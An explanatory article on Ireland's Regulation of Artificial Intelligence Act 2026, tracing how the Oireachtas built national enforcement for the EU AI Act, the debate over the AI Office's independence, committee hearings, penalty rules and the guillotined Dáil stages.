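# Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 in the Oireachtas

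## Why Ireland needed a law of its own, and by when

The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 lets Irish regulators enforce the European Union's AI Act. The government introduced it as a Bill in June 2026 in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, which consists of the President, the Dáil (lower house) and the Seanad (upper house). The President signed it on 21 July 2026. The Act gives regulators powers to investigate and fine companies, and it sets up a coordinating body, the AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann). It adds no new duties for companies that build or use AI, because those duties come from the EU and were already law in Ireland.

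### What an EU regulation leaves to each state

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets heavy duties (risk assessment, documentation, human oversight) for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, in hiring or at borders. It sets lighter transparency duties for chatbots and similar systems, and none for most other software, such as spam filters. General-purpose models, the large models that other products build on, have their own chapter, which the European Commission enforces through its AI Office. That office is separate from the similarly named Irish one.

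The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies without national legislation, unlike a directive, which each state must implement through its own law. Its final article, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, makes it "directly applicable in all Member States". The first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. From that day, a company in Cork running a banned social-scoring system was breaking the law, even though the Oireachtas had not passed any legislation to implement the Act.

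Without a national law, nobody in Ireland could do much to enforce the AI Act. The Act leaves each member state to choose and equip the bodies that supervise AI systems, and to set penalties within EU ceilings. The Government of Ireland's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) gives as the reason for legislating that the Act's duties have direct effect, but their supervision and enforcement need national law. The parliamentary library's digest for members, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), likewise describes the Bill as infrastructure for enforcing obligations that companies already have.

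### What Ireland owed, and when

The earliest and easiest deadline was 2 November 2024, by which each state had to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Ireland named nine on 31 October 2024, including the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, the Data Protection Commission and the Ombudsman for Children. According to the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation*, the nine bodies took on no new tasks. They were to gain extra powers from 2 August 2026, such as access to the documentation that AI developers and users must keep.

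By 2 August 2025, each state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, a regulator that supervises AI systems in its field and enforces the AI Act there. It also had to name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent bodies that check high-risk systems before they go on sale. One authority had to serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. The state also had to set its rules on penalties and notify the Commission of them by the same date.

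Ireland named its regulators four days before this deadline but missed the deadline for penalty rules. Those rules came only with the 2026 Act, and the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought nearly all of that Act into operation on 31 July 2026, almost a year late. Until then, Ireland had prohibitions in force and regulators responsible for them, but no Irish penalties to impose.

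The AI Act was to apply generally from 2 August 2026, and each member state was to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by then. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test new AI systems before release. Ireland had its enforcement law in operation two days before that date. Its performance on the sandbox is harder to judge, because the EU postponed that deadline by a year six days before it was due.

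### Two ministers and fifteen authorities

Two politicians led the work. Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, is the cabinet member responsible for the AI Act in Ireland. Niamh Smyth, a Minister of State (junior minister) in the same department, is responsible for trade promotion, artificial intelligence and digital transformation.

Smyth set out her mandate on 19 February 2025, a few weeks into the job, in the Dáil Éireann debate *Maximising Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She introduced herself as the first Minister of State in Ireland with AI in the title. Most of her speech was about getting businesses to use AI. The government wanted at least 75% of enterprises to be using cloud computing, AI and data analytics by 2030. The share using AI had risen from 8% in 2023 to 14.9% in 2024, which Smyth called promising but not enough. Late in the speech she turned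 to regulation, which she presented mainly as a source of public trust, and gave an assurance that the vast majority of AI systems would face no rules under the AI Act. She said that the department was still working out with others which authorities should enforce the Act, and that Burke would bring a proposal to the government within weeks. One deputy then asked whether the government would take up a proposal from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties for an advisory forum that would include civil society groups and people affected by AI, such as teachers and actors.

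Burke's proposal went to the government on 4 March 2025, and the government approved what it calls a distributed model, in which existing regulators would each enforce the AI Act in the sector they already knew. The alternative was a single specialist agency, which Spain chose. The Law Society of Ireland's *Eight bodies named to enforce EU’s AI Act* lists the regulators first chosen, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the Health Products Regulatory Authority. The government put off naming a lead regulator to coordinate them.

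A second decision, on 22 July 2025, extended the list. By September, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment counted 15 authorities and placed Ireland among the first six member states to reach that point (*Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation*, 2025). It also promised a national AI office by 2 August 2026. The department reasoned that a new regulatory function should go to the body that already has the related remit and expertise. For example, a bank's credit-scoring system goes to the Central Bank, which already inspects the bank. But 15 bodies can interpret the same regulation differently, and the department acknowledged that the model needs strong central coordination to keep them consistent.

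### What S.I. 366 did and could not do

Burke put these decisions into law partly through a statutory instrument, a kind of secondary law that a minister makes without a Bill. The instrument is the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025), S.I. 366 of 2025, available in the Irish Statute Book. Burke signed it on 25 July 2025, and the official gazette published notice of it on 29 July.

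It has six regulations and a schedule, and it only designates authorities. Seven, including Burke as minister, became national competent authorities, most of them for particular kinds of product. The Central Bank became responsible for AI in regulated financial services, and the Data Protection Commission for AI in sensitive areas such as law enforcement and border control. Burke, the Minister for Transport, the Health Products Regulatory Authority and the communications regulator became notifying authorities. Burke also became the single point of contact. Matheson's *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight* describes that arrangement as a stopgap until primary legislation created the AI Office.

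So only ten of the "15 designated authorities" of September 2025 had been designated in law. The five missing from the instrument were the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the health service, the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission. The omission of the Workplace Relations Commission mattered because hiring and managing workers is one of the AI Act's high-risk areas, and it had no specialist regulator under the instrument. According to Lynch and Davis, the General Scheme left the five missing authorities to an amendment of the 2025 regulations. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) has since added further market surveillance authorities.

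The larger gap was in powers. S.I. 366 does not let an authority demand documents or impose a fine, and it contains no procedure for a company to contest one. It was also not a natural way to create the AI Office. Burke made the instrument under section 3 of the European Communities Act 1972, which allows ministers to give effect to EU law by regulation. That power is a weak basis for the office, which was an Irish policy choice. As Lynch and Davis point out, the EU AI Act does not require any state to have one. The contents of the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) suggest what was missing: an establishment day, a board with rules for appointment and resignation, and a ministerial power to give the office directions, which bears on the later dispute over its independence.

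### How the EU moved the dates

While Ireland was preparing its law, the EU was changing the AI Act's timetable. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to amend the Act and postpone parts of it. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it in Luxembourg on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). This was less than a week before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

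The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final omnibus, give two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards for how companies should comply were late, and so were the national authorities. Ireland was unusual because it listed its authorities early but was late with everything needed to make that list useful.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
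| --- | --- | --- |
| States name competent authorities and set penalty rules | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General application of the AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, apart from the postponements below |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 |
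| At least one national regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems listed by use (Annex III: hiring, education, border control and others) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by EU product law (Annex I: medical devices, lifts, toys and others) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Several summaries differ from the adopted text. Lynch and Davis, writing on 23 June before the Council vote, date the new ban to 2 August 2026, four months too early. They also give two different dates for sandboxes, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2026, and neither is the adopted one. Matheson dates the ban correctly but says the marking duty is postponed to December, without mentioning that the four-month extension applies only to systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems had to comply from the start.

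The new ban is aimed at what the press calls "nudifier" apps. It prohibits supplying a system whose purpose is to generate such material. It also prohibits supplying a system that can foreseeably and repeatably produce the material without significant technical modification, if the supplier has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A person or company using a system breaks the rule only by using it to generate such material. Like the rest of the AI Act, the ban is directly applicable law in Ireland, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

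Two other changes affect the Irish authorities. The omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Several of these companies run their European business from Dublin, so Irish regulators lose some of the most prominent cases. An Irish authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can send a reasoned request through the national single point of contact, and the AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. The fundamental rights bodies also have less direct access to companies' documentation. Under the amended AI Act, they ask the market surveillance authority for it, and the authority obtains it for them if necessary.

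These changes gave companies 16 more months to comply with the Annex III high-risk rules, which make up much of what the 15 authorities will eventually enforce. Those rules were therefore no longer a reason to pass the Irish Bill quickly. The case for passing it quickly in the summer of 2026 was that Ireland had received no extension on penalties, where it was already in default, and that the general application date had not changed. The speed itself then became a grievance.

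### From General Scheme to commencement

An Irish government Bill usually starts as a General Scheme, an outline under numbered heads that the government approves and publishes before lawyers draft the full text. A parliamentary committee then examines the outline, normally with hearings and a report, in a stage called pre-legislative scrutiny. Outside witnesses have the best chance of changing the Bill at this stage because the wording is not yet fixed. The government published the General Scheme of the AI Bill on 4 February 2026, and the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment was responsible for scrutinising it.

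The full Bill followed on 19 June. A Bill passes through five stages in the house where it starts. First Stage is the formal introduction. At Second Stage, members debate the general principle and vote on whether to go on. Lynch and Davis give 24 June as the scheduled date for this Bill's Second Stage. At Committee Stage, members go through the text section by section and have their main chance to amend it. Report Stage allows another round of amendments, and Final Stage is the vote to pass the Bill. The other house then goes through the same stages without the formal introduction, and if the Seanad amends a Dáil Bill, the Dáil has to consider the changes. The government can shorten any of this with a guillotine, an order that ends debate at a fixed time with a single vote, even if members have not reached all the amendments.

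The President's signature turns the Bill into an Act, but section 1 leaves a minister to set by order when it takes effect. The order that Burke's department published covers the whole Act except two paragraphs of the definition of "applicable market surveillance authority" in section 78.

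## Committee hearings and reports before the Bill, June 2025 to June 2026

Two parliamentary committees worked on AI regulation before the Bill appeared, and news reports tend to call either one "an Oireachtas committee". The Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Committee), which Malcolm Byrne chaired from 2025, studies AI policy in general. The Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (the Enterprise Committee) shadows Burke's department and carried out the formal pre-legislative scrutiny. The AI Committee published recommendations on the new AI Office but had no formal role in examining the General Scheme. Witnesses before both committees objected to how much control the government would keep over the office.

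### The first plan: an office inside the department

In October 2025 the government planned to put the office inside the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the AI Committee to oppose this. Its executive director, Joe O'Brien, and a senior fellow, Kris Shrishak, wanted an independent body with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts. According to the broadcaster RTÉ, their model was the Data Protection Commission, which investigates and fines companies under EU data protection law.

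The department's description of the office helps to explain the objection. The Irish Times' *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears* (2025) quotes the department describing the office as a focal point for AI "encompassing regulation, innovation and deployment". An office with all three jobs would promote AI while helping to regulate it, and it would sit in a department whose junior minister had a target for getting businesses to use more AI.

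The State also uses AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reports that ICCL wanted a public register of every algorithmic system that public bodies use, and that it asked how the State would decide to adopt such systems and how it would inform the people affected. Another witness, Ms Keatinge, told the committee about a Danish system that uses citizenship as an indicator and picks out characteristics it treats as unusual in Denmark, such as household size. She said this could amount to social scoring, which the EU AI Act bans. If an Irish public body ran a similar system, a government department would be coordinating the regulators who had to deal with it.

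Liam Herrick, chief commissioner of the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), told the same committee that Ireland's approach had to rest on human rights and equality as well as competitiveness and innovation. He also criticised campaigns against regulation, which the commission believed would remove protections for the sake of corporate profits, according to IHREC's *AI poses threats to privacy, dignity, and equality if not properly regulated*.

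### What the AI Committee recommended

The AI Committee published its first interim report on 16 December 2025, with 85 recommendations drawn from its first seven public meetings. Most had little to do with the coming Bill. The Echo's *‘Immediate, co-ordinated’ approach to AI needed across government* lists a citizens' assembly on AI, a national register of AI risks and a literacy campaign running from primary schools to workplaces. The committee also wanted the law to require technology companies to make their products safe for children.

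The committee accepted much of ICCL's reasoning about the office. eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation* reports that the committee asked for the office to have the "necessary" independence, resources and technical experts, so that the State's own design and use of AI would not conflict with the office's support for other regulators. The word "necessary" is vague, and a minister could accept the recommendation without moving the office. The committee also said that Ireland should treat the EU AI Act as a minimum.

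The committee also called for an immediate, coordinated approach to AI across all of government, and wanted the AI Office to lead it, according to RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*. This fits awkwardly with the office's other role of helping to police the State's use of AI, which requires some distance from ministers, because a body that leads government policy needs to be close to them. Smyth committed to having the office running by August 2026, according to the law firm William Fry's summary of the report, *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*.

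The second interim report came out on 9 June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, welcomed it and highlighted its renewed call for a citizens' assembly. The second report went further than the first on the AI office. FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026), a web article that credits RTÉ News, reports that the committee made 39 recommendations and wanted a standalone State agency with its own budget and adequate technical expertise, as well as mandatory public registers of AI use in public services. ICCL had made similar requests the previous October.

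FoxxeLabs describes the government's plan at that date as a unit of the department. That description was out of date, because the General Scheme had proposed a separate statutory body four months earlier. The demand for a separate budget was still relevant, but it came very late, as the government approved the finished Bill for publication eight days after the report. On 11 June, between the report and the approval, Fianna Fáil's *Ó Cearúil Appointed Chairperson of Oireachtas Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, had appointed Naoise Ó Cearúil to chair the committee.

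### What the General Scheme proposed

Burke referred the General Scheme to the Enterprise Committee on 28 January 2026, a week before the government published it. The scheme set out the AI Office, the powers of the sectoral regulators and the penalties. Mondaq's *Ireland Publishes Blueprint for National AI Enforcement* notes that fines could reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious violations.

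The office's legal position had changed since October. The Government of Ireland now proposed a "statutory independent body" under the remit of the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment issued General Scheme* describes it as an independent corporate body, which the minister would establish on a day he chose. It would have a board, act as the single point of contact and coordinate the regulators. Separate heads covered a cooperation forum, a regulatory sandbox, reports of serious incidents and the procedure for AI systems that present a risk.

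The committee received the General Scheme of the Data Bill 2025 at the same time, which was to give effect to a different EU law, the Data Act. IoD Ireland's *Ireland’s AI & Data Laws*, a factsheet for company directors, lists its subjects as access to data, data sharing, interoperability and rights to complain. Burke told the committee he meant to combine the two schemes into one Bill during drafting.

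The government still had this plan when it published its legislative programme for summer 2026. Lynch and Davis record that the programme listed a single "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill and Non-Personal Data Bill 2026" for priority publication. The Bill published on 19 June had none of the data provisions. Dropping them left a shorter Bill to get through both Houses before August, though it still had 139 sections. The committee had divided its four hearings between two schemes, and only one of them became part of the Bill.

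### Four hearings and a call for submissions

The Enterprise Committee held its first hearing on 4 February 2026, the day the government published the General Scheme, so outside groups had little chance to prepare a response to the text. On 6 March the committee invited written submissions on how Ireland should regulate AI, what the new office should do, how the law would affect businesses, workers, consumers and public services, and what safeguards people needed. Further hearings followed on 15 April, 6 May and 13 May. Business and human rights witnesses appeared at separate hearings in May. Lynch and Davis say the committee heard "selected stakeholders" at the four hearings but do not name them.

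Ibec, Ireland's main business lobby, appeared on 6 May. The Oireachtas' *Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026) lists an opening statement by Erik O'Donovan, Ibec's head of digital economy policy. Besides the size of the fines, his members had a stake in how regulation was organised. Under the distributed model, a company that sells similar software to banks, hospitals and employers could answer to a different Irish regulator for each customer. Such a company has its own reasons to want a capable central office. In discussing the AI Committee's second report, FoxxeLabs says that the office's independence and capacity affect the cost of compliance and how predictable the rules are.

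Businesses also had an interest in Ireland adding nothing to the EU's requirements. The government's position suited them, as it called the Bill a "technical implementing measure" when approving it in June. But some businesses had reason to want strict enforcement. IRMA, which represents the recorded music industry, asked the committee to promote full application and strong enforcement of the AI Act, arguing that a coherent enforcement framework supports competitiveness. Record companies need AI developers to keep and disclose records because they otherwise cannot tell whether a developer has used their music lawfully.

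Large companies had another way to reach ministers. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum 15 April 2026* (2026) shows Smyth meeting representatives of Google, IBM, Microsoft Ireland, Stripe and other firms on the day of the committee's second hearing. O'Donovan attended for Ibec. The attendance list is not evidence that they discussed the Bill or influenced it, but such access is part of the background to IHREC's complaint a month later that Ireland might put industry interests first.

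IHREC appeared on 13 May. In *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026), it said that the proposed system risked having too little independence, resources and transparency. It argued that the office would be under "ministerial and executive control", contrary to the letter and spirit of the AI Act. It asked for a compulsory national register of AI systems used by public bodies, as ICCL had, and for proper powers and resources for the nine fundamental rights bodies, of which it is one.

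Herrick presented this as a choice between a system that protects people's rights and one that "prioritises speed and industry interests over accountability". IHREC's *Observations on the General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill* welcomed the General Scheme as an opportunity to build in safeguards, but warned that the wish to attract technology companies could shape policy at the expense of rights.

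### The submission on children's rights

On 13 April, the Ombudsman for Children's Office, another of the nine bodies, sent the committee a head-by-head submission on the General Scheme. It found that the words "child" and "children" appeared in the text only in the Ombudsman's title. The office's list of functions did not mention fundamental rights either.

| Head of the General Scheme | Change the Ombudsman for Children's Office wanted |
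| --- | --- |
| 9: functions of the AI Office | A duty to ensure that AI use complies with fundamental rights and children's rights; technical expertise for the rights bodies |
| 18 and 19: the board and appointments to it | Members with expertise in children's rights, and members from diverse groups |
| 34: cooperation forum | Inclusion of the nine fundamental rights bodies |
| 35: regulatory sandbox | Child rights impact assessments as a key component |
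| 42: serious incidents | A clear duty to notify the rights bodies, with a time limit |
| 44: testing of high-risk systems | Compulsory guidelines, developed in consultation with the rights bodies |
| 53: systems presenting a risk | A definition of "vulnerable groups" that includes everyone under 18 |

Most of these changes concern how Irish public bodies are organised and what they must consider, which Ireland is largely free to decide. The submission also called for new Irish laws on products, which would prohibit "nudification" apps and recommender systems that profile children, and require age verification for AI chatbots. It argued that the AI Act sets minimum standards and leaves Ireland free to add safeguards, citing the AI Committee's "minimum baseline" recommendation.

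That argument is weaker for products than for institutions. Under the AI Act's first recital, member states cannot restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. Ireland may be able to introduce some of these rules through other laws, such as online safety law, but a general ban added to this Bill would still have invited a challenge under EU law. For nudification apps, the EU removed the problem by adopting its own ban in the Digital Omnibus.

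### How independent was the "independent" office?

By the spring of 2026, the General Scheme had met part of ICCL's case by proposing to make the office a separate legal body created by statute, no longer a unit of the department. The remaining dispute was over how much that status mattered while a minister kept other forms of control over the office.

One of these was funding. ICCL had asked for a dedicated budget, and the AI Committee repeated the request in June, after the General Scheme had promised statutory independence. A legally separate body can still depend on its parent department for its funding each year. IHREC's complaint about resources also covered the wider system, and the Ombudsman for Children's Office asked for an explicit commitment to fund the rights bodies' use of their new powers.

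Appointments were another issue. ICCL wanted a commissioner, as in data protection, where a named officeholder answers for decisions. The General Scheme instead provided for a board, with members recommended by the Public Appointments Service, the State's recruitment body, which gives some protection against a minister choosing allies. But the Ombudsman for Children's Office objected that the scheme did not specify what expertise members should have, so it would have allowed a board drawn entirely from business and technology.

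The office's tie to the department was the hardest issue to settle. IHREC relied on the AI Act's requirement that national authorities use their powers independently and without bias. That requirement is binding, but it is weaker than EU data protection law, which demands "complete independence" and forbids data protection authorities to take instructions from anyone. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for authorities in general and does not require them to be outside a ministry. Ireland had already designated Burke himself as a competent authority in 2025. If IHREC's reading is right, that designation is at least as doubtful as the plan for the office.

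The government could also point to the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which works under the same department and still investigates companies. The AI Office was to be mainly a coordinator. Under the distributed model, the Central Bank or the Data Protection Commission would decide whether to pursue a particular company, so a minister who pressured the office would not control the case. ICCL's comparison with the Data Protection Commission is therefore imperfect.

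Even so, a coordinator influences how 15 authorities interpret the same law, and the enterprise department that provides this office's money and mandate also promotes business. The critics' strongest argument is that the office's staff may come to see regulation as the department does, even if no minister interferes in a case.

The government responded publicly by restating the office's status. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), dated 17 June, calls it an "independent statutory body". In the same announcement, as quoted by Lynch and Davis, Burke called it a "strong, independent institution". Neither phrase addresses IHREC's objection about the minister's control over the office, which everyone agreed would be statutory.

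### A Bill before the scrutiny report

The Enterprise Committee was best placed to press for a fuller answer, since a scrutiny report would normally set out the changes it wanted, but the committee did not produce one in time. Lynch and Davis wrote on 23 June that it had published neither its report on the General Scheme nor the outcome of its public consultation. By then the government had published the full Bill, 37 days after the last hearing, and the Dáil was due to begin debating it the next day. Drafters could still have taken account of the hearings and submissions, but they had no agreed findings from the committee, and any later report came too late to shape the text that Burke brought to the Dáil.

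## From publication to signature, June and July 2026

The Bill took 32 days to go from introduction to signature. The government approved it for publication on 17 June 2026, and Burke introduced it in the Dáil two days later as Bill No. 69 of 2026. The Dáil held the Second Stage debate on 24 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), and completed the remaining stages on the evening of 30 June. The Seanad held its Second Stage debate on 1 July and passed the Bill later that month. President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July.

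### Who controls the AI Office

The Bill had 139 sections in ten Parts, with four Schedules, and left out the data-sharing provisions once planned. In Part 2, which set up the AI Office of Ireland, the government responded to the winter and spring argument about the office's independence. The explanatory memorandum, the government's section-by-section guide to the Bill, shows that the response was mixed.

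Section 8 makes the office a separate legal body that can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Section 9 requires it to act independently but to have regard to the government's policy priorities. Its functions include coordinating the market surveillance authorities, promoting AI literacy and innovation, and advising the Minister. The Minister can add functions by regulation after consulting other ministers.

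The Minister also appoints the board, which consists of a chairperson and six ordinary members. As in the General Scheme, the Public Appointments Service recommends the candidates. Serving members of the Oireachtas, the European Parliament and local councils are ineligible. The Minister can remove a board member for reasons such as misbehaviour or a serious conflict of interest or, more broadly, because effective governance requires it. Before removing a member, the Minister must give notice, hear the member's case and consider the board's views.

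A chief executive runs the office and answers to the board. The memorandum is slightly confusing about who can dismiss the chief executive, because it gives the board that power but leaves the final decision to the Minister, who must explain a dismissal to both Houses in writing. The office's staffing also needs ministerial approval.

Section 11 is the clearest example of the ministerial control that IHREC had objected to. It allows the Minister to issue written directions requiring the office to comply with government policy on AI. The Minister must lay each direction before both Houses, so it cannot stay private. Three of the office's functions are exempt, and the Minister may not issue directions about Part 6, which covers adjudication and fines. A minister could not use a direction to protect a particular company from a fine, but could probably use one to make the office give more weight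 to the government's AI strategy.

ICCL and the AI Committee had asked for a dedicated budget, but under section 37 the Minister funds the office from money that the Oireachtas votes, so the office depends on the department's annual allocation. The office must publish an annual report and submit its accounts to the Comptroller and Auditor General. Its chief executive must answer to the Public Accounts Committee on spending and to other Oireachtas committees on general administration. The Bill also amended the Freedom of Information Act 2014 so that the public can request some of the office's records but not others.

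Several other requests from the hearings correspond to particular sections of the Bill.

| What witnesses asked for | What the Bill provided |
| --- | --- |
| A register of AI systems that public bodies use | Section 43: a register of specified incidents and systems, including prohibited practices and serious incidents involving high-risk AI |
| Board members with expertise in children's rights | Section 12: provisions for balanced representation |
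| A place for the nine fundamental rights bodies in the cooperation forum | Section 45: a forum for the authorities that enforce the AI Act, which the office may set up |
| A clear duty to tell the rights bodies about serious incidents | Section 57: a duty on market surveillance authorities to notify the relevant public bodies |
| Technical expertise for the rights bodies | Section 59: a right to ask a market surveillance authority to test a high-risk system when the documents are not enough |

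The rights bodies were most successful on incidents and testing, where the AI Act already required something, and less successful on the register. ICCL and IHREC wanted people to be able to look up which algorithms the State uses before anything goes wrong. A register built around banned practices and serious incidents is more useful to regulators than to someone who wants to know how a public body handled their application.

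Section 42, which was less contentious, moved the role of single point of contact from Burke to the office and revoked the 2025 provision that had given it to him.

### From investigation to fine

The 2025 regulations had named regulators but given them no enforcement powers. The Bill set out graduated powers for them, which the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment outlined on 17 June. A regulator would normally begin with notices requiring a company to comply. It could then prohibit or seize a product, and finally seek a fine or a prosecution.

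Section 58 lets regulators require the provider of a high-risk system to hand over documentation, source code and the data used to train and test the system. Refusing is an offence punishable by a fine, a prison sentence or both. Section 54 gives companies some protection by making it an offence for the authorities and people associated with them to breach the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

Under the general regime in Part 6, a regulator cannot on its own fine a company. It investigates and takes the case to an independent adjudicator, who decides whether there was a breach and what the penalty should be. The High Court must then confirm the fine. Irish regulatory law tends to divide the work this way partly because the Constitution reserves the administration of justice to the courts, with limited exceptions. The division also gives a company two chances to have someone outside the regulator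 examine the case, though this takes longer.

The maximum amounts come from Article 99 of the AI Act:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information

The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for running a banned system.

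Two regulators have their own procedures. The Central Bank uses the sanctions process it already applies to financial firms, which the Bill extended to the AI Act by amending the Central Bank Act 1942. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission gets a new process through changes to the Competition and Consumer Protection Act 2014. The distributed model therefore applies to punishment as well as supervision. A bank and a recruitment agency that break the same article of the AI Act can go through different Irish procedures. The AI Office can do little to change that through coordination.

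### The Second Stage debate

Smyth opened the Dáil debate on 24 June. She called AI "one of the defining technologies of our era" and credited it with speeding up scientific discovery and improving healthcare, but warned that without oversight it could amplify discrimination, manipulate people's behaviour and exploit the vulnerable. According to The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026), she said the AI Office would be Ireland's contact point for the Commission and other member states, promote AI literacy, and run a regulatory sandbox to support start-ups and smaller firms.

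Her case for the Bill rested on two claims. One was that it "neither adds to nor alters" the obligations that the AI Act places on companies. This is correct. The offence of refusing to hand over source code, for example, attaches an Irish penalty to a duty that EU law already imposes. But most of the changes that critics had requested at the hearings were to Irish institutions, and the Oireachtas could make those without adding to companies' obligations.

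Smyth also claimed that Ireland had to have its supervisory and enforcement system in place by 2 August. Her claim was stronger at the time than it looks in hindsight, because the Council had not yet adopted the postponement of the high-risk rules, so they were still legally due to apply in less than six weeks.

Rose Conway-Walsh of Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, welcomed the Bill and accepted the August deadline, which she noted fell during Ireland's EU presidency. Most of her speech, as transcribed in Videoparlament's *Rose Conway-Walsh* (2026), was about what the Bill left out.

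She said the office would work only if it had enough independence, staff and money. She wanted its board to have expertise in computer science, human rights and equality law, workers' rights, consumer protection and working with civil society. She also warned of a conflict between the State's own use of AI, its promotion of innovation and its duty to enforce the rules. The AI Committee had raised much the same concern in December.

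Conway-Walsh then attributed redundancies at Covalen, an outsourcing company that had recently told 720 workers it was letting them go, to advances in AI. She also cited an estimate by the Economic and Social Research Institute and the Department of Finance that AI could displace around 7% of Irish jobs, or almost 200,000, in the short to medium term. She called for a national strategy on AI and employment, and wanted the new office to promote AI that supports good jobs, regional development and public services.

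That last request is hard to reconcile with her warning about conflicts of interest. A duty to promote useful AI, even for workers' benefit, would expand the promotional role that made people doubt the office's independence.

Conway-Walsh wanted copyright protection for artists, designers and writers whose work AI systems replicate without consent. She also called for clear labels on AI-generated content and full compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Bill was poorly suited to most of this, because the AI Act covers labelling, data protection has its own law and regulator, and the AI Act's copyright duties fall on the makers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission supervises. At most, an Irish Bill could have provided the money and staff to enforce the parts that are Ireland's responsibility. An amendment could therefore have most easily addressed her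 points about resources and the board.

She agreed with the government on small businesses. She warned against over-regulating AI and adding to their paperwork, and asked the State to support them early on.

### Two hours for the remaining stages

The government proposed a guillotine for Tuesday, 30 June. Under the Oireachtas' *Order of Business* (2026), Committee Stage and all remaining Dáil stages would end after two hours at most. The single closing vote would cover only the amendments the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment had tabled or accepted.

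When time runs out, a minister's amendment goes through with the Bill even if nobody has discussed it. But an opposition amendment that the House has not reached falls without a vote of its own, unless the Minister has agreed to take it. Opposition members lose the chance to make the government vote openly against, say, a guaranteed budget for the AI Office. Two hours for 139 sections comes to about 52 seconds a section, before counting the Schedules or any speeches on amendments.

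The AI Bill was the last of three Bills on the agenda that day with the same two-hour limit. The others dealt with a strategic gas reserve and passenger numbers at Dublin Airport. The House kept to the proposed timetable, and the Bill completed its Dáil stages that day (Chartered Governance Institute, 2026).

Paul Murphy, a People Before Profit deputy who sits on the AI Committee, objected during the debate to the government's two-hour limit. According to the transcript that accompanies Videoparlament's *Paul Murphy*, he said the discussion belonged in a committee room. He said members, including himself, were making general speeches of the Second Stage kind because this was their last chance to speak on the Bill. The debate had not yet reached section 9 when he spoke, and he said he hoped it would.

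Some of the amendments under discussion were meant to make the office more independent. Murphy assumed that the Minister would reject them all. He considered the office "subordinate to the Department of Enterprise" and thought that placing it there showed that the government saw AI mainly as a business opportunity. He went much further than Conway-Walsh, arguing that AI was currently doing more harm than good. He said it contributed to climate change, job losses, misogyny and mental illness and accelerated genocide, but accepted that it had good uses in weather forecasting and healthcare.

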